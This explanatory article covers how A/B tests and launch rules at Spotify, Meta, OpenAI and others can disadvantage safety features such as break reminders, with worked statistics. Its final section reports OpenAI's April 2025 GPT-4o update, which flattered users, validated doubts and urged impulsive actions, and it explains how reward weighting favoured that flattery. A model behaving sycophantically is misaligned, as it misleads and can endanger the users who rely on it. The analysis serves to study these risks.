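# How A/B testing and launch metrics treat safety features at AI companies

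## How product experiments decide what is released

An A/B test randomly assigns users to either a changed version of a product or the existing one, then compares the two groups' metrics. Search engines, online shops and social networks have long used such tests to choose which changes to keep, and the makers of AI chatbots now use them too. Some of the changes they test are safety features, which are meant mainly to protect users' welfare or prevent harm, such as a limit on conversation length or a chatbot tone that flatters users less. A safety feature can reduce how much people use the product, which is much of what the tests measure.

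Nearly all large internet companies use A/B tests to judge changes to their software. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), a paper from a meeting of thirteen organisations including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Netflix, calls the tests ubiquitous for this purpose.

### From proposal to release

Suppose a company that runs a chatbot wants to show people a reminder to take a break after an hour of continuous conversation. An engineer builds the reminder so that it can be on for some accounts and off for others. Software then assigns accounts to the two versions at random. The people who get the reminder form the treatment group, the rest form the control group, and each person sees the same version on every visit. Companies usually start with a small share of users. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company's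 public description of how it changes its search engine, gives 0.1% of people as the usual starting point.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a feature differ from people who don't. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) give an example from Microsoft's Office 365 subscription in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the standard textbook on the subject. Customers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel. This was because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less, not because crashes make customers loyal. When users are randomly assigned to two large groups, a difference between the groups comes either from the change being tested or from chance.

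While the test runs, the company logs what people do and computes metrics from the logs. Google's metrics for its search engine include what people click on, how many searches they make and how often they abandon a search. For the chatbot, suppose each group has a million users, and 40.0% of the control group and 39.8% of the treatment group come back the next day. The estimated effect of the reminder is a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the share of users who return.

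Some gap would appear between any two random groups, so an analyst computes a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repeated experiments. For two shares p₁ (control) and p₂ (treatment), each measured on n users, the interval is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With these numbers, the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to −0.06 percentage points. Because the whole interval is below zero, the company can be fairly confident that the reminder reduces the number of returning users. With only ten thousand users in each group, the interval around the same gap would run from about −1.6 to +1.2 points, and the company couldn't tell whether the reminder lowered returns. A company with hundreds of millions of users can therefore detect losses that a small company would miss.

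The results go to a launch review, where people with authority over the product decide whether to release the change to all users, revise it or drop it. At Google, experienced engineers and data analysts review the data on every proposed change to Search, alongside legal and privacy experts. Google does not launch a change unless it can show an improvement. In 2023 the company ran 16,871 experiments on live search traffic and made 4,781 launches. According to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which draws on practice at the music-streaming company Spotify, the rules of thumb behind release decisions are seldom transparent and often vary from team to team. The paper proposes a formal rule instead.

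### The metrics

A success metric is one that a change must improve to justify release. A guardrail metric is one that the change must not worsen by more than a set amount. In the Spotify paper's example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail metric is minutes of podcasts played. If a team redesigned the app to promote music, the guardrail metric would show whether the redesign had reduced podcast listening.

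Companies with many metrics often want a single number for ranking versions of a product. This number, called the overall evaluation criterion, is frequently a weighted sum of metrics. Microsoft's criterion for its search engine, Bing, weighs advertising revenue against measures of users' experience, including the number of sessions per person. Ranking by revenue alone would favour a page full of advertisements, which would bring in money for a while but drive people away.

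Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by active days, sessions, time spent or messages sent. One Facebook measure was L6/7, the fraction of people who logged in on at least six of the previous seven days. A return rate is the share of users who come back within a day or a week. Someone who uses a chatbot on Monday and again on Tuesday counts towards the one-day rate. A holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps on the old version for months to measure long-run effects. A news app might send alerts to everyone except one reader in a hundred, then check after six months whether readers with alerts still open the app more often.

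### Why companies adopted the practice

Most ideas for improving a product don't improve it. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. In heavily tuned products such as Bing and Google's search engine, the success rate on some measures was 10 to 20%. Later figures from other companies are similar. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 12% of experiments win in the two divisions that run most of the company's tests. In *Minimum Viable Experimentation*, a dbt Labs podcast episode, Sean Taylor guessed from his experience at Facebook that between one in ten and one in six experiments were fit to ship.

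If ideas fail that often, a manager's confidence is a poor guide to which ones will work. The textbook calls the manager's view the HiPPO, short for "highest paid person's opinion", and gives an example from Amazon. Greg Linden, an engineer there, built a prototype that recommended products based on what a shopper had already put in the cart. A senior vice-president of marketing thought it would distract people from paying and forbade further work. Linden tested it anyway, the feature won by a wide margin, and Amazon launched it. At Bing, an employee proposed longer advertisement headlines in 2012, and the idea waited more than six months until a developer tried it. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

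People who ran testing programmes at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn chose these stories, and they call such successes uncommon. The failure rates are better evidence because several companies found similar ones. But "failure" in those figures means only that a change did not raise a chosen metric, and the change may still have helped someone.

Tests can also help safety by exposing a harmful change before it reaches everyone, or by showing that a protective change pays for itself. Microsoft tested a defence against malicious software that inserted extra advertisements into Bing's pages, in an experiment that could affect 3.8 million users. Users with the protection searched more successfully and came back more often, pages loaded faster, and annual revenue rose by several million dollars.

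Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, writes that Spotify reverses 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect that something has got worse. The post appears on the blog for the testing product that Spotify sells, and its explanation of the 42% also includes changes that merely failed to improve their target, so the share that would have done damage is probably lower. Catching even half that many bad changes would still be valuable. Every Spotify experiment must have guardrails for app stability and core engagement, among others. The engagement guardrail would flag a bug that makes people listen less, but also a feature that helps people listen less on purpose. Rydberg says a guardrail should prompt an investigation into the loss, with people still making the decision.

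Kohavi and colleagues argue that someone testing better food on a cruise ship should either give passenger safety so much weight that no improvement to the menu could offset a loss of it, or make safety a guardrail. They treat crashes as the software equivalent. Software can log each crash as it happens, but it has no comparable log entry for a user growing dependent on a chatbot.

### What an experimentation culture looks like

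Part of what people in the industry call an "experimentation culture" is the habit of giving teams numerical goals. *Organizational Metrics* (2020), another chapter of the textbook, describes the common system of "objectives and key results", in which a company sets a long-term objective and tracks shorter-term measurable results that lead towards it. Bing's relevance team of several hundred people had the job of raising a single metric by 2% a year. The team earned credit towards the 2% only after repeating a successful experiment and measuring the gain again, which kept lucky results out of the total.

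Individual employees are also accountable for the goals. Meta (2025), Facebook's parent company, says that it places a data scientist in every product team and holds data scientists at every level up to vice-president accountable for the team's outcomes. At Spotify, more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year on the mobile app's home screen alone. Reviews start from the experiment results. Taylor recalled that most Facebook engineers who built a change ended up in a review meeting where colleagues told them, with good reasons, that it would not ship.

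*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes how Facebook decided which machine-learning models to release for its news feed, according to Krishna Gade, who managed the feed's engineering from 2016 to 2018. Teams tested each new model on a small subset of users and measured likes, comments and shares. If a model reduced engagement too much, Facebook discarded it. Otherwise, the company released it and kept monitoring engagement. Every few days, Gade's engineers received alerts that likes or comments were down and had to work out why. Facebook used the same procedure for models that ranked posts and models that caught posts breaking its rules.

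Hao also reports that Facebook tied performance reviews and salaries to the successful completion of projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance. A former researcher told Hao that his team had proposed showing less depressing material to users who engaged with melancholy posts, rather than maximising engagement alone. He said leaders hesitated over anything that lowered engagement. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal, so the account rests on one anonymous source.

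A company can also release a change it knows will lower a metric. Bing's advertising team shipped a package of changes every month, and Kohavi and colleagues mention that some packages were known to reduce revenue because of legal requirements or limits on advertising space.

### How usage metrics came to OpenAI

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and did not have these habits at first. It released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a demonstration, and the chatbot became a mass consumer product almost at once. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces the change to early 2023, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current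 and former employees.

Nick Turley, who had joined in 2022 to help develop commercial products and later became head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that the step was "controversial at the time". Until then, the company had judged research demonstrations by whether they impressed people. Turley paraphrased his colleagues as asking why it would matter whether people used the thing. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, had a different concern. She had been alarmed in 2020 by vulnerable people's reliance on companion chatbots built with OpenAI's technology, and she told the newspaper that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks.

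By April 2025, OpenAI's product team was treating the share of people who returned daily or weekly as an important measure. OpenAI defends the measure by saying that people come back to a useful tool. That is reasonable up to a point, but a return rate doesn't distinguish people who came back because the last answer helped from people who came back compulsively.

OpenAI also hired many people from large technology firms, and in September 2025 it bought Statsig, a platform for A/B tests, for $1.1 billion (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B*, 2025). OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) said the platform had "already played a central role in how we ship". Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, had spent a decade in consumer engineering at Meta, and the deal put him in charge of product engineering for ChatGPT.

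### Three ways to test a chatbot model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined A/B tests with other evidence in May 2025. An offline evaluation scores a new model's answers to a fixed set of test material, without involving users. OpenAI used such evaluations for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, some of which could block a release, and those mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. In expert testing, which the company informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether its behaviour seems right.

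Once a model looked like an improvement and had gone through the safety checks, OpenAI ran an A/B test. It gave the model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025) reported that Google was also showing searchers two AI-written responses side by side and asking which they preferred. These preferences measure users' first impressions of an answer, but finding out whether a model changes how often people come back requires comparing separate groups of users over time.

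Each method has its own limits. An offline evaluation covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Experts can notice things nobody anticipated, but they read a limited number of conversations, and their impressions are hard to weigh against numerical results. An A/B test covers many real conversations but measures only what the company has chosen to count. The methods can also give conflicting results, as they did for an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025.

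### Rare benefits and immediate costs

Companies choose metrics partly by what they can measure in time. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (2020), Kohavi, Tang and Xu require a metric to be measurable within the length of the experiment and sensitive enough to show a change. They suggest a period of one to two weeks for the overall evaluation criterion. The number of users who return each day easily meets these conditions.

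Suppose that one user in 100,000 would come to serious harm during the test without the break reminder, and that the reminder halves this risk. With a million people in each group, the company should expect about ten cases without the reminder and five with it. The 95% confidence interval for a difference that size runs from roughly thirteen fewer cases with the reminder to three more, so the test could not establish that the reminder reduced serious harm, even if the company found every case. The same test was large enough to establish that the reminder lowered next-day returns by 0.2 percentage points. A two-week test would also miss slow benefits, such as people sleeping better or depending less on the chatbot six months later.

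## What the release rule does to a feature that lowers usage

Mårten Schultzberg, Sebastian Ankargren and Mattias Frånberg, who work on Spotify's testing platform, wrote *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, which describes the rule the company uses to turn test results into a release recommendation. The core of the rule is that a team should ship a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. "Non-inferior" means that the data rule out a loss larger than a margin the team set beforehand.

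The full rule also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that no check on the experiment itself fail, such as the check that the two groups are the expected sizes. According to Spotify's engineering blog, the company wrote the first version in 2020 after studying how its teams already made decisions. The core rule was unchanged when Spotify updated its summary of the paper in May 2026.

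People can overrule the recommendation. Spotify accepts that the rule doesn't suit every decision, such as one that depends partly on factors outside the experiment. Many decisions about safety features would depend on such factors. But a team that wants an exception has to argue against a negative recommendation, and the arithmetic below shows how often a protective feature would get one. A chatbot company could apply the same rule using active days per week instead of minutes of music.

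### Three tests

For a metric where higher is better, the true effect of a change, δ, is the metric's average with the change minus its average without it. The experiment gives an estimate, d, of δ and a standard error, SE, which measures how far d typically falls from δ by chance. Each test starts with an assumption about δ and rejects it only if the data contradict it strongly enough.

| Test | Starting assumption | What the test can establish | Condition |
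|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | δ ≤ 0 | δ > 0, a gain | d / SE > z |
| Non-inferiority | δ ≤ −m | δ > −m, no loss as large as m | (d + m) / SE > z |
| Inferiority | δ ≥ 0 | δ < 0, a loss | d / SE < −z |

Here m is the non-inferiority margin, and the cutoff z sets how strong the evidence must be. Setting z to 1.645 allows a 5% chance of error in one direction, the level used in the Spotify paper's simulations. Setting it to 1.96 allows 2.5%, which matches an ordinary 95% confidence interval. For a metric where lower is better, such as crashes, the signs flip.

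Suppose the margin is 0.5%, and a test estimates a loss of 0.1% with a confidence interval from −0.6% to +0.4%. The change fails the non-inferiority test because a loss of 0.6% is plausible, but it passes the inferiority test because a gain is plausible too. With four times as many users, the interval around the same estimate would run from −0.35% to +0.15%, and the change would pass both tests.

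A change can also be both non-inferior and inferior. If a very large test shows a loss of 0.3%, give or take 0.1, the loss is real but within the margin. Spotify's full rule blocks that change. The paper defends checking for both as protection against teams that set their margins too wide.

### Why each guardrail enlarges the test

The power of a test is the chance that it finds evidence of the effect it tests for when that effect is real. Companies commonly plan for 80%. Suppose a harmless change must pass ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power to show that the change is harmless. The chance that it passes all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the company would reject nearly nine in ten harmless changes.

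The Spotify paper corrects for this by giving each metric more power. If the company accepts a chance β of rejecting a good change, and there are G guardrails, it should design every test for a power of

1 − β / (G + 1)

The 1 in G + 1 stands for the success requirement. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several things going wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Here that sum is (G + 1) × β / (G + 1), which is β. With ten guardrails and β at 20%, each test needs about 98% power, which takes slightly more than twice as many users as 80% power does.

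In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, a good change shipped 26% of the time under the uncorrected design and 86% under the corrected one.

A change has to show a significant improvement on only one success metric, so with ten of them a useless change would have ten chances to do so by luck. The company therefore divides the permitted error rate by the number of success metrics. Guardrails don't need this stricter significance level, because a change must pass all of them, and adding more doesn't make a bad change more likely to pass.

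The power correction protects good changes from rejection, but it requires a larger or longer test. Spotify's guide to guardrail metrics describes the correction as a way to keep detecting real regressions, but in the paper's formulas, the significance level of the non-inferiority test does that.

A team that volunteers to add a safety guardrail such as user distress slows its own experiment, especially when the outcome is rare. According to the paper, experimenters hesitate to include metrics that would need too many users.

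### A break reminder under the rule

In a second version of the break reminder example, the test measures active days and acute distress. Without the reminder, people use the chatbot an average of 3.0 days a week, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The reminder lowers the average by 0.8%, or 0.024 days. It also lowers the share of users in acute distress in a given week by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.135%.

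These effects are invented, but the starting share is realistic. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI published rough estimates with *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users showed indicators of suicide or self-harm and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15% was 1.2 million people, and a tenth of that would be 120,000 people a week.

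The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / Δ²

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the metric in the two groups and Δ is the true difference between them. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance in a two-sided test and the 0.84 to 80% power. For active days, each variance is 2.2² and Δ is 0.024, which gives about 132,000 users per group. For distress, each variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of users affected, and Δ is 0.00015. That gives about 993,000, more than seven times as many.

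If the company sizes the test to detect the change in usage, it should expect about 198 distressed users in the control group and 178 in the group with the reminder. Chance alone typically moves that gap by 19 in either direction. The test would therefore find a significant benefit only 17 to 18% of the time, but would find the loss of usage 80% of the time.

The guardrail is even harder to pass. If the margin for active days is a 0.5% drop, or 0.015 days, and the standard error is about 0.0086 days, the estimated change must be at least −0.015 + 1.96 × 0.0086, which is slightly above zero. The test would have to show usage rising, even though the reminder lowers it. The reminder passes in about 0.13% of tests, or 0.35% with the looser cutoff of 1.645.

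A bigger experiment would make the reminder less likely to pass the release rule. With a million users in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, but it would also be almost certain that the usage loss exceeds the margin. Widening the margin to about 1.1% would give the reminder a good chance of passing the non-inferiority test with that many users. The reminder would still fail Spotify's condition that no metric be significantly worse, because a loss of 0.8% would be more than seven standard errors below zero. To launch the reminder, the company would have to exempt active days from the rule or overrule the recommendation.

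A negative recommendation after the smaller test has some justification. The loss is real, a drop in active days can mean that a feature annoys people, and the team usually can't show from its data that the reminder helped anyone. The larger test usually provides that evidence, but the recommendation under the rule is still negative.

A team could choose an outcome that is easier to measure. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%, and a small test can detect an effect that large. But this kind of metric measures the chatbot's replies, so a company would still have to assume that better replies reduce distress.

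### When safety is the guardrail

The roles can also be reversed, with active days as the success metric and distress as the guardrail. Suppose the company tests a warmer tone that raises active days by 0.8% and weekly distress by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%. The outcome depends heavily on which test the company applies to distress. The table gives the chance that a change passes the guardrail, with a cutoff of 1.96 and a non-inferiority margin of 5% of the starting rate.

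| Test applied to distress | Users per group | Change that raises distress by a tenth | Change with no effect on distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferiority | 132,000 | 84% | 97.5% |
| Non-inferiority | 132,000 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Inferiority | 4.2 million | under 0.1% | 97.5% |
| Non-inferiority | 4.2 million | under 0.1% | 80% |

With an inferiority test and 132,000 users per group, the harmful tone passes the guardrail 84% of the time. It also has an 80% chance of showing a significant gain in usage, so the company would ship it about two times in three if the two results are independent. A non-inferiority test stops it almost every time, but at that sample size it also stops 93% of harmless changes. When there is too little data, changes usually pass an inferiority test and fail a non-inferiority test.

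The two tests agree more often as the amount of data grows. A strict test of distress needs two groups of 4.2 million users. Together these are about 1% of the total for a company with 800 million weekly users, so that company can run the test. A companion app with a million users cannot, and would have to accept a wider margin, measure something more common than distress, or decide without the test.

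In practice, companies seem to lean towards the permissive test. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta, that most testing platforms pass a supposedly neutral change if its confidence interval contains zero, and that teams often give up on non-inferiority tests because small margins require so many users. They give no counts, but they know one very large testing programme from the inside. They object that the zero-in-the-interval rule rewards scarce data, because a noisier experiment has a wider interval and so passes more easily. Spotify also uses inferiority tests for the metrics it monitors automatically, because these tests need no margin. The Spotify paper acknowledges that failing to find a loss "provides no evidence" that there isn't one.

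Airbnb closed part of this gap by setting a minimum precision. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), the company flagged a change for review if its estimated effect on a metric fell below a threshold. It also required the standard error to be smaller than a fraction of that threshold, such as 0.8, so that a team couldn't pass by running a very small test. A chatbot company that used a 5% threshold for distress would need about 830,000 users per group before it could read the result. For especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, Airbnb could add a check that flagged any statistically significant loss, however small.

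### Small losses over many launches

Even a well-run non-inferiority test permits some loss at each launch. Suppose a chatbot company tracks how often the chatbot directs people in crisis to help, and sets the margin at 0.5%. If each of twenty launches lowers that rate by 0.3%, every launch is within the margin, but the rate falls by about 5.8% in total (1 − 0.997²⁰).

No single test would reveal this, because each one compares a new version with the current product, which already contains the earlier losses. Detecting a 0.3% loss also takes nearly 400 times as many users as detecting a 5.8% loss. A holdout group that received none of the twenty changes would reveal the total with far fewer users, and long-running tests roughly like this have led Facebook and Google to change their conclusions.

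Losses add up like this only if most launches move the rate in the same direction. If launches were as likely to raise it as to lower it, the changes would largely cancel out. The risk is greatest where changes that raise usage also tend to weaken protection, because a company that picks launches by the success metric will then keep choosing them.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Alcain and colleagues describe a "'Safe' Winner's Curse", in which teams keep adjusting a change until one version passes the guardrails by luck. A change whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one non-inferiority test at the 1.96 cutoff, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in twenty independent attempts.

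### What a weighted criterion pays for safety

For the break reminder, a simple overall evaluation criterion would be

score = active days per user − λ × share of users in distress

The weight λ (lambda) is the number of active days the company would give up to spare one person a week of acute distress. The reminder lowers usage by 0.024 active days per user and prevents 0.00015 person-weeks of acute distress per user, so it raises the score only if λ is greater than 0.024 / 0.00015, or 160. A company with a weight of 100 would reject the reminder, and one with a weight of 200 would prefer to ship it.

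Any weighted sum gives distress a weight, λ, though few people would want to state it in a meeting. If the formula leaves distress out, λ is zero. If analysts choose the weights to predict revenue or retention, distress counts only as far as distressed people spend less or leave. Kohavi and colleagues advise weighting safety so heavily that nothing can offset it, which amounts to a very large λ.

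Writing the weight down at least lets people argue about it. The statistical problem remains, however, because the rare outcome makes the score noisy. At a weight of 200, the reminder's net benefit is so small relative to that noise that the company would need about 27 million users per group to detect it with 80% power, ignoring any correlation between usage and distress. At a weight of 1,000, it would need about 1.4 million.

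### Guardrails based on expected loss

Alcain and colleagues propose replacing the pass-or-fail test with an estimate of how much the company should expect to lose by launching. They have in mind changes that aren't meant to move any metric, such as moving code to a new system. For an estimate d with standard error s, and with no prior assumption about the effect, the expected loss is

E = s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

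where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The result equals the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. Possible gains don't offset possible losses. The company blocks the change if E is above one threshold, sends it to human review if E falls between that and a lower threshold, and launches it otherwise.

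The paper tests the idea on 17 past experiments, of which an expert committee had launched 14 and blocked three. A blocking threshold of 1% of the metric's value reproduced every decision, and further discussion with the experts led to a review threshold of 0.3%. When the researchers left out each experiment in turn and predicted the committee's decision, they got all 14 launches and two of the three blocks right. A simpler rule based only on the probability of a loss did equally well. The test shows that the method can imitate one committee, though it included only three blocks and can't show whether the committee was right.

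Those thresholds would treat the invented chatbot changes differently than the earlier tests did. If the break reminder is tested with 132,000 users per group and the estimate equals its true effect, the expected loss of active days is 0.8%, so the reminder goes to human review. A rule that blocked any change with more than an 80% probability of a loss would stop it, because a loss is 99.7% probable. Expected loss shows a reviewer that the harm to usage is small, even though it is nearly certain.

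The method is strict when a safety metric is noisy. Suppose a test of that size shows exactly no change in distress from the warmer tone. The confidence interval contains zero, so the tone passes under the common rule. But the standard error is 10% of the starting rate, which makes the expected loss 4%, well above the blocking threshold. Even if the estimate stayed at zero, the team would need about 2.1 million users per group to bring the expected loss down to 1%.

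Alcain and colleagues suggest that a central board set the tolerances, which would require the company to state how much loss it will accept. They say the board can judge a launch with several metrics by the worst one, which they recommend for non-negotiable measures such as server errors, or add up the losses using agreed weights. The paper doesn't discuss safety features, but a board could treat distress as non-negotiable and allow safety features a larger loss of usage. If the board treated active days as non-negotiable, judging by the worst metric would count against the break reminder.

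The paper also considers using past launches to adjust noisy estimates. If most past launches had no effect, the calculation pulls a new estimate towards zero. This reduces false alarms, but according to the paper, a company then needs much stronger evidence to block a harmful launch. For a rare harm, where most estimates are noisy, that could make the method much less strict.

### AI agents that run the experiments

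Some companies now hand parts of this process to AI agents. *AgentX* (2026) describes one such system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The agents propose changes to the video feed's recommendations, write the code, manage A/B tests and judge the results. During a three-week deployment, three copies of the system turned 374 ideas into 100 live experiments and ten changes fit for full release. On the main feed, the changes raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561%. Each copy ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer working manually.

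*AgentX* deliberately avoids blocking a change over a drop in any single metric. The system combines several business objectives into a score based on lifetime value, a measure of what a user is worth to the company over time. Severe deterioration in a guardrail still stops a change, while moderate deterioration sends it to human review, where it can proceed if the gain is large enough. People also create each A/B test and authorise its wider rollout. One set of agent instructions in the appendix is stricter and rules out keeping a change tested on both of Kuaishou's apps if there is a guardrail violation on either one.

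The argument for combining metrics is that letting any single metric veto a launch rejects too many good changes. If a company checks twenty independent metrics and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless change sets off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Airbnb's experience also favours review over automatic blocking. InfoQ reports that its guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month and that the company stopped only about five after review. Automatic vetoes would have blocked about twenty more launches a month, though nobody has shown that all twenty were harmless. A safety feature could benefit from the same flexibility. Strict vetoes would reject the break reminder for lowering active days, without any discussion, whereas under AgentX's approach it might at least reach a reviewer.

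A safety metric may have little influence on a score built from business value. A feed that keeps a distressed person watching late at night may raise that person's lifetime value. The exception for large gains adds to this danger, because the more a change increases usage, the more deterioration a reviewer can justify. Reviewers also need time, and the number of experiments running at once in Kuaishou's deployment rose from 15 to 60 in three weeks.

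AgentX also records failed experiments so that its agents don't repeat them. For example, after a change damages a retention guardrail, the system treats similar proposals as high-risk. This saves effort on bad ideas, but it could also teach agents to stop proposing protective features that make people return less often, so reviewers would never see those features.

The Chinese games company NetEase uses vetoes in a system that improves the recommendation feeds in its gaming-community app. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how the system scores each candidate by a weighted sum of metrics but discards any candidate whose loss on a protected metric exceeds a set limit, however high its score. Unlike AgentX, the system works on its own only through the tests on stored data. Engineers decide which candidates go into an A/B test, and people decide on full release in a launch review.

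A veto of this kind would prevent the company from trading a protected safety metric for watch time, but it would protect watch time just as firmly if the company listed that as a protected metric. The system also compares the measured loss directly with the limit, so a feature can pass even if the data don't rule out a loss above the limit. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) illustrates this risk with a simulation of ride-hailing in New York. A platform had to choose where to offer drivers extra pay without harming service in neglected areas by more than a set amount. When it relied on the best estimate alone, 16% of its choices broke the limit. When it required a cautious lower bound to stay within the limit, only 0.06% did, but in about a quarter of the runs it found no option it could safely choose.

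Zhang and colleagues found a version of the drift problem in their own system. When AutoLR keeps a change, that version becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so a change accepted through luck distorts every later comparison, and the record can look like steady progress. They call this the "KEEP ratchet." An optional safeguard required a larger gain when results were noisy, but it was switched off during the period they audited. Resetting the baseline would also let losses on a protected metric accumulate, even if each stayed within its limit. They couldn't check for this across the 1,586 completed evaluations, because structured guardrail records survived for only part of the main feed's history and none of the video feed's.

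## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after the update did well in an A/B test. Four days later the company began withdrawing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI explained its decision in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer postmortem on 2 May, which also describes its testing methods. The New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries adds employees' accounts of the same decision. OpenAI's account and the newspaper's mostly agree, but they differ on how clearly staff had warned about the problem.

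### How the update won

OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments to a model's training separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. For the April update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They wanted to improve the model's science and coding, as well as vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful of versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave those to some users in an A/B test.

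Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the number of testers, the length of the test or the size of the gain. HH combined changes to memory, training data and the use of feedback, so the test compared whole models and couldn't show how much of the gain came from flattery.

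Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did the "vibe check" on HH. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH felt off. The team thought it prolonged conversations too readily and validated users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account in its postmortem. It acknowledged that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But it also said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy, unless the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, the people who approved HH had access to a specific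 warning about sycophancy.

In each account, OpenAI had to choose whether to trust the good evaluation and A/B results or the testers' subjective impressions, and it launched because users had responded well. The postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the A/B metrics, but the detail about daily returns comes only from the employees.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining almost at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later described more serious behaviour, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

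Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

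An invented example shows how an extra signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the original reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up a share w of the total reward, the candid answer leads by

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w

At a weight of 15%, the candid answer is still ahead by 0.11, so training still favours candour. Above one third, training favours flattery. Changes that look harmless individually can also reverse the lead when combined. If three changes each cut the original lead of 0.20 by 0.09, any one of them leaves the candid answer ahead, but all three together put it behind by 0.07.

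OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also suspected that user memory contributed, because it had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, more simply, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

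OpenAI had relied on user approval before this update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o was so popular that engineers kept using this data in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

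Researchers had identified the general risk before April 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that agreement with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred.

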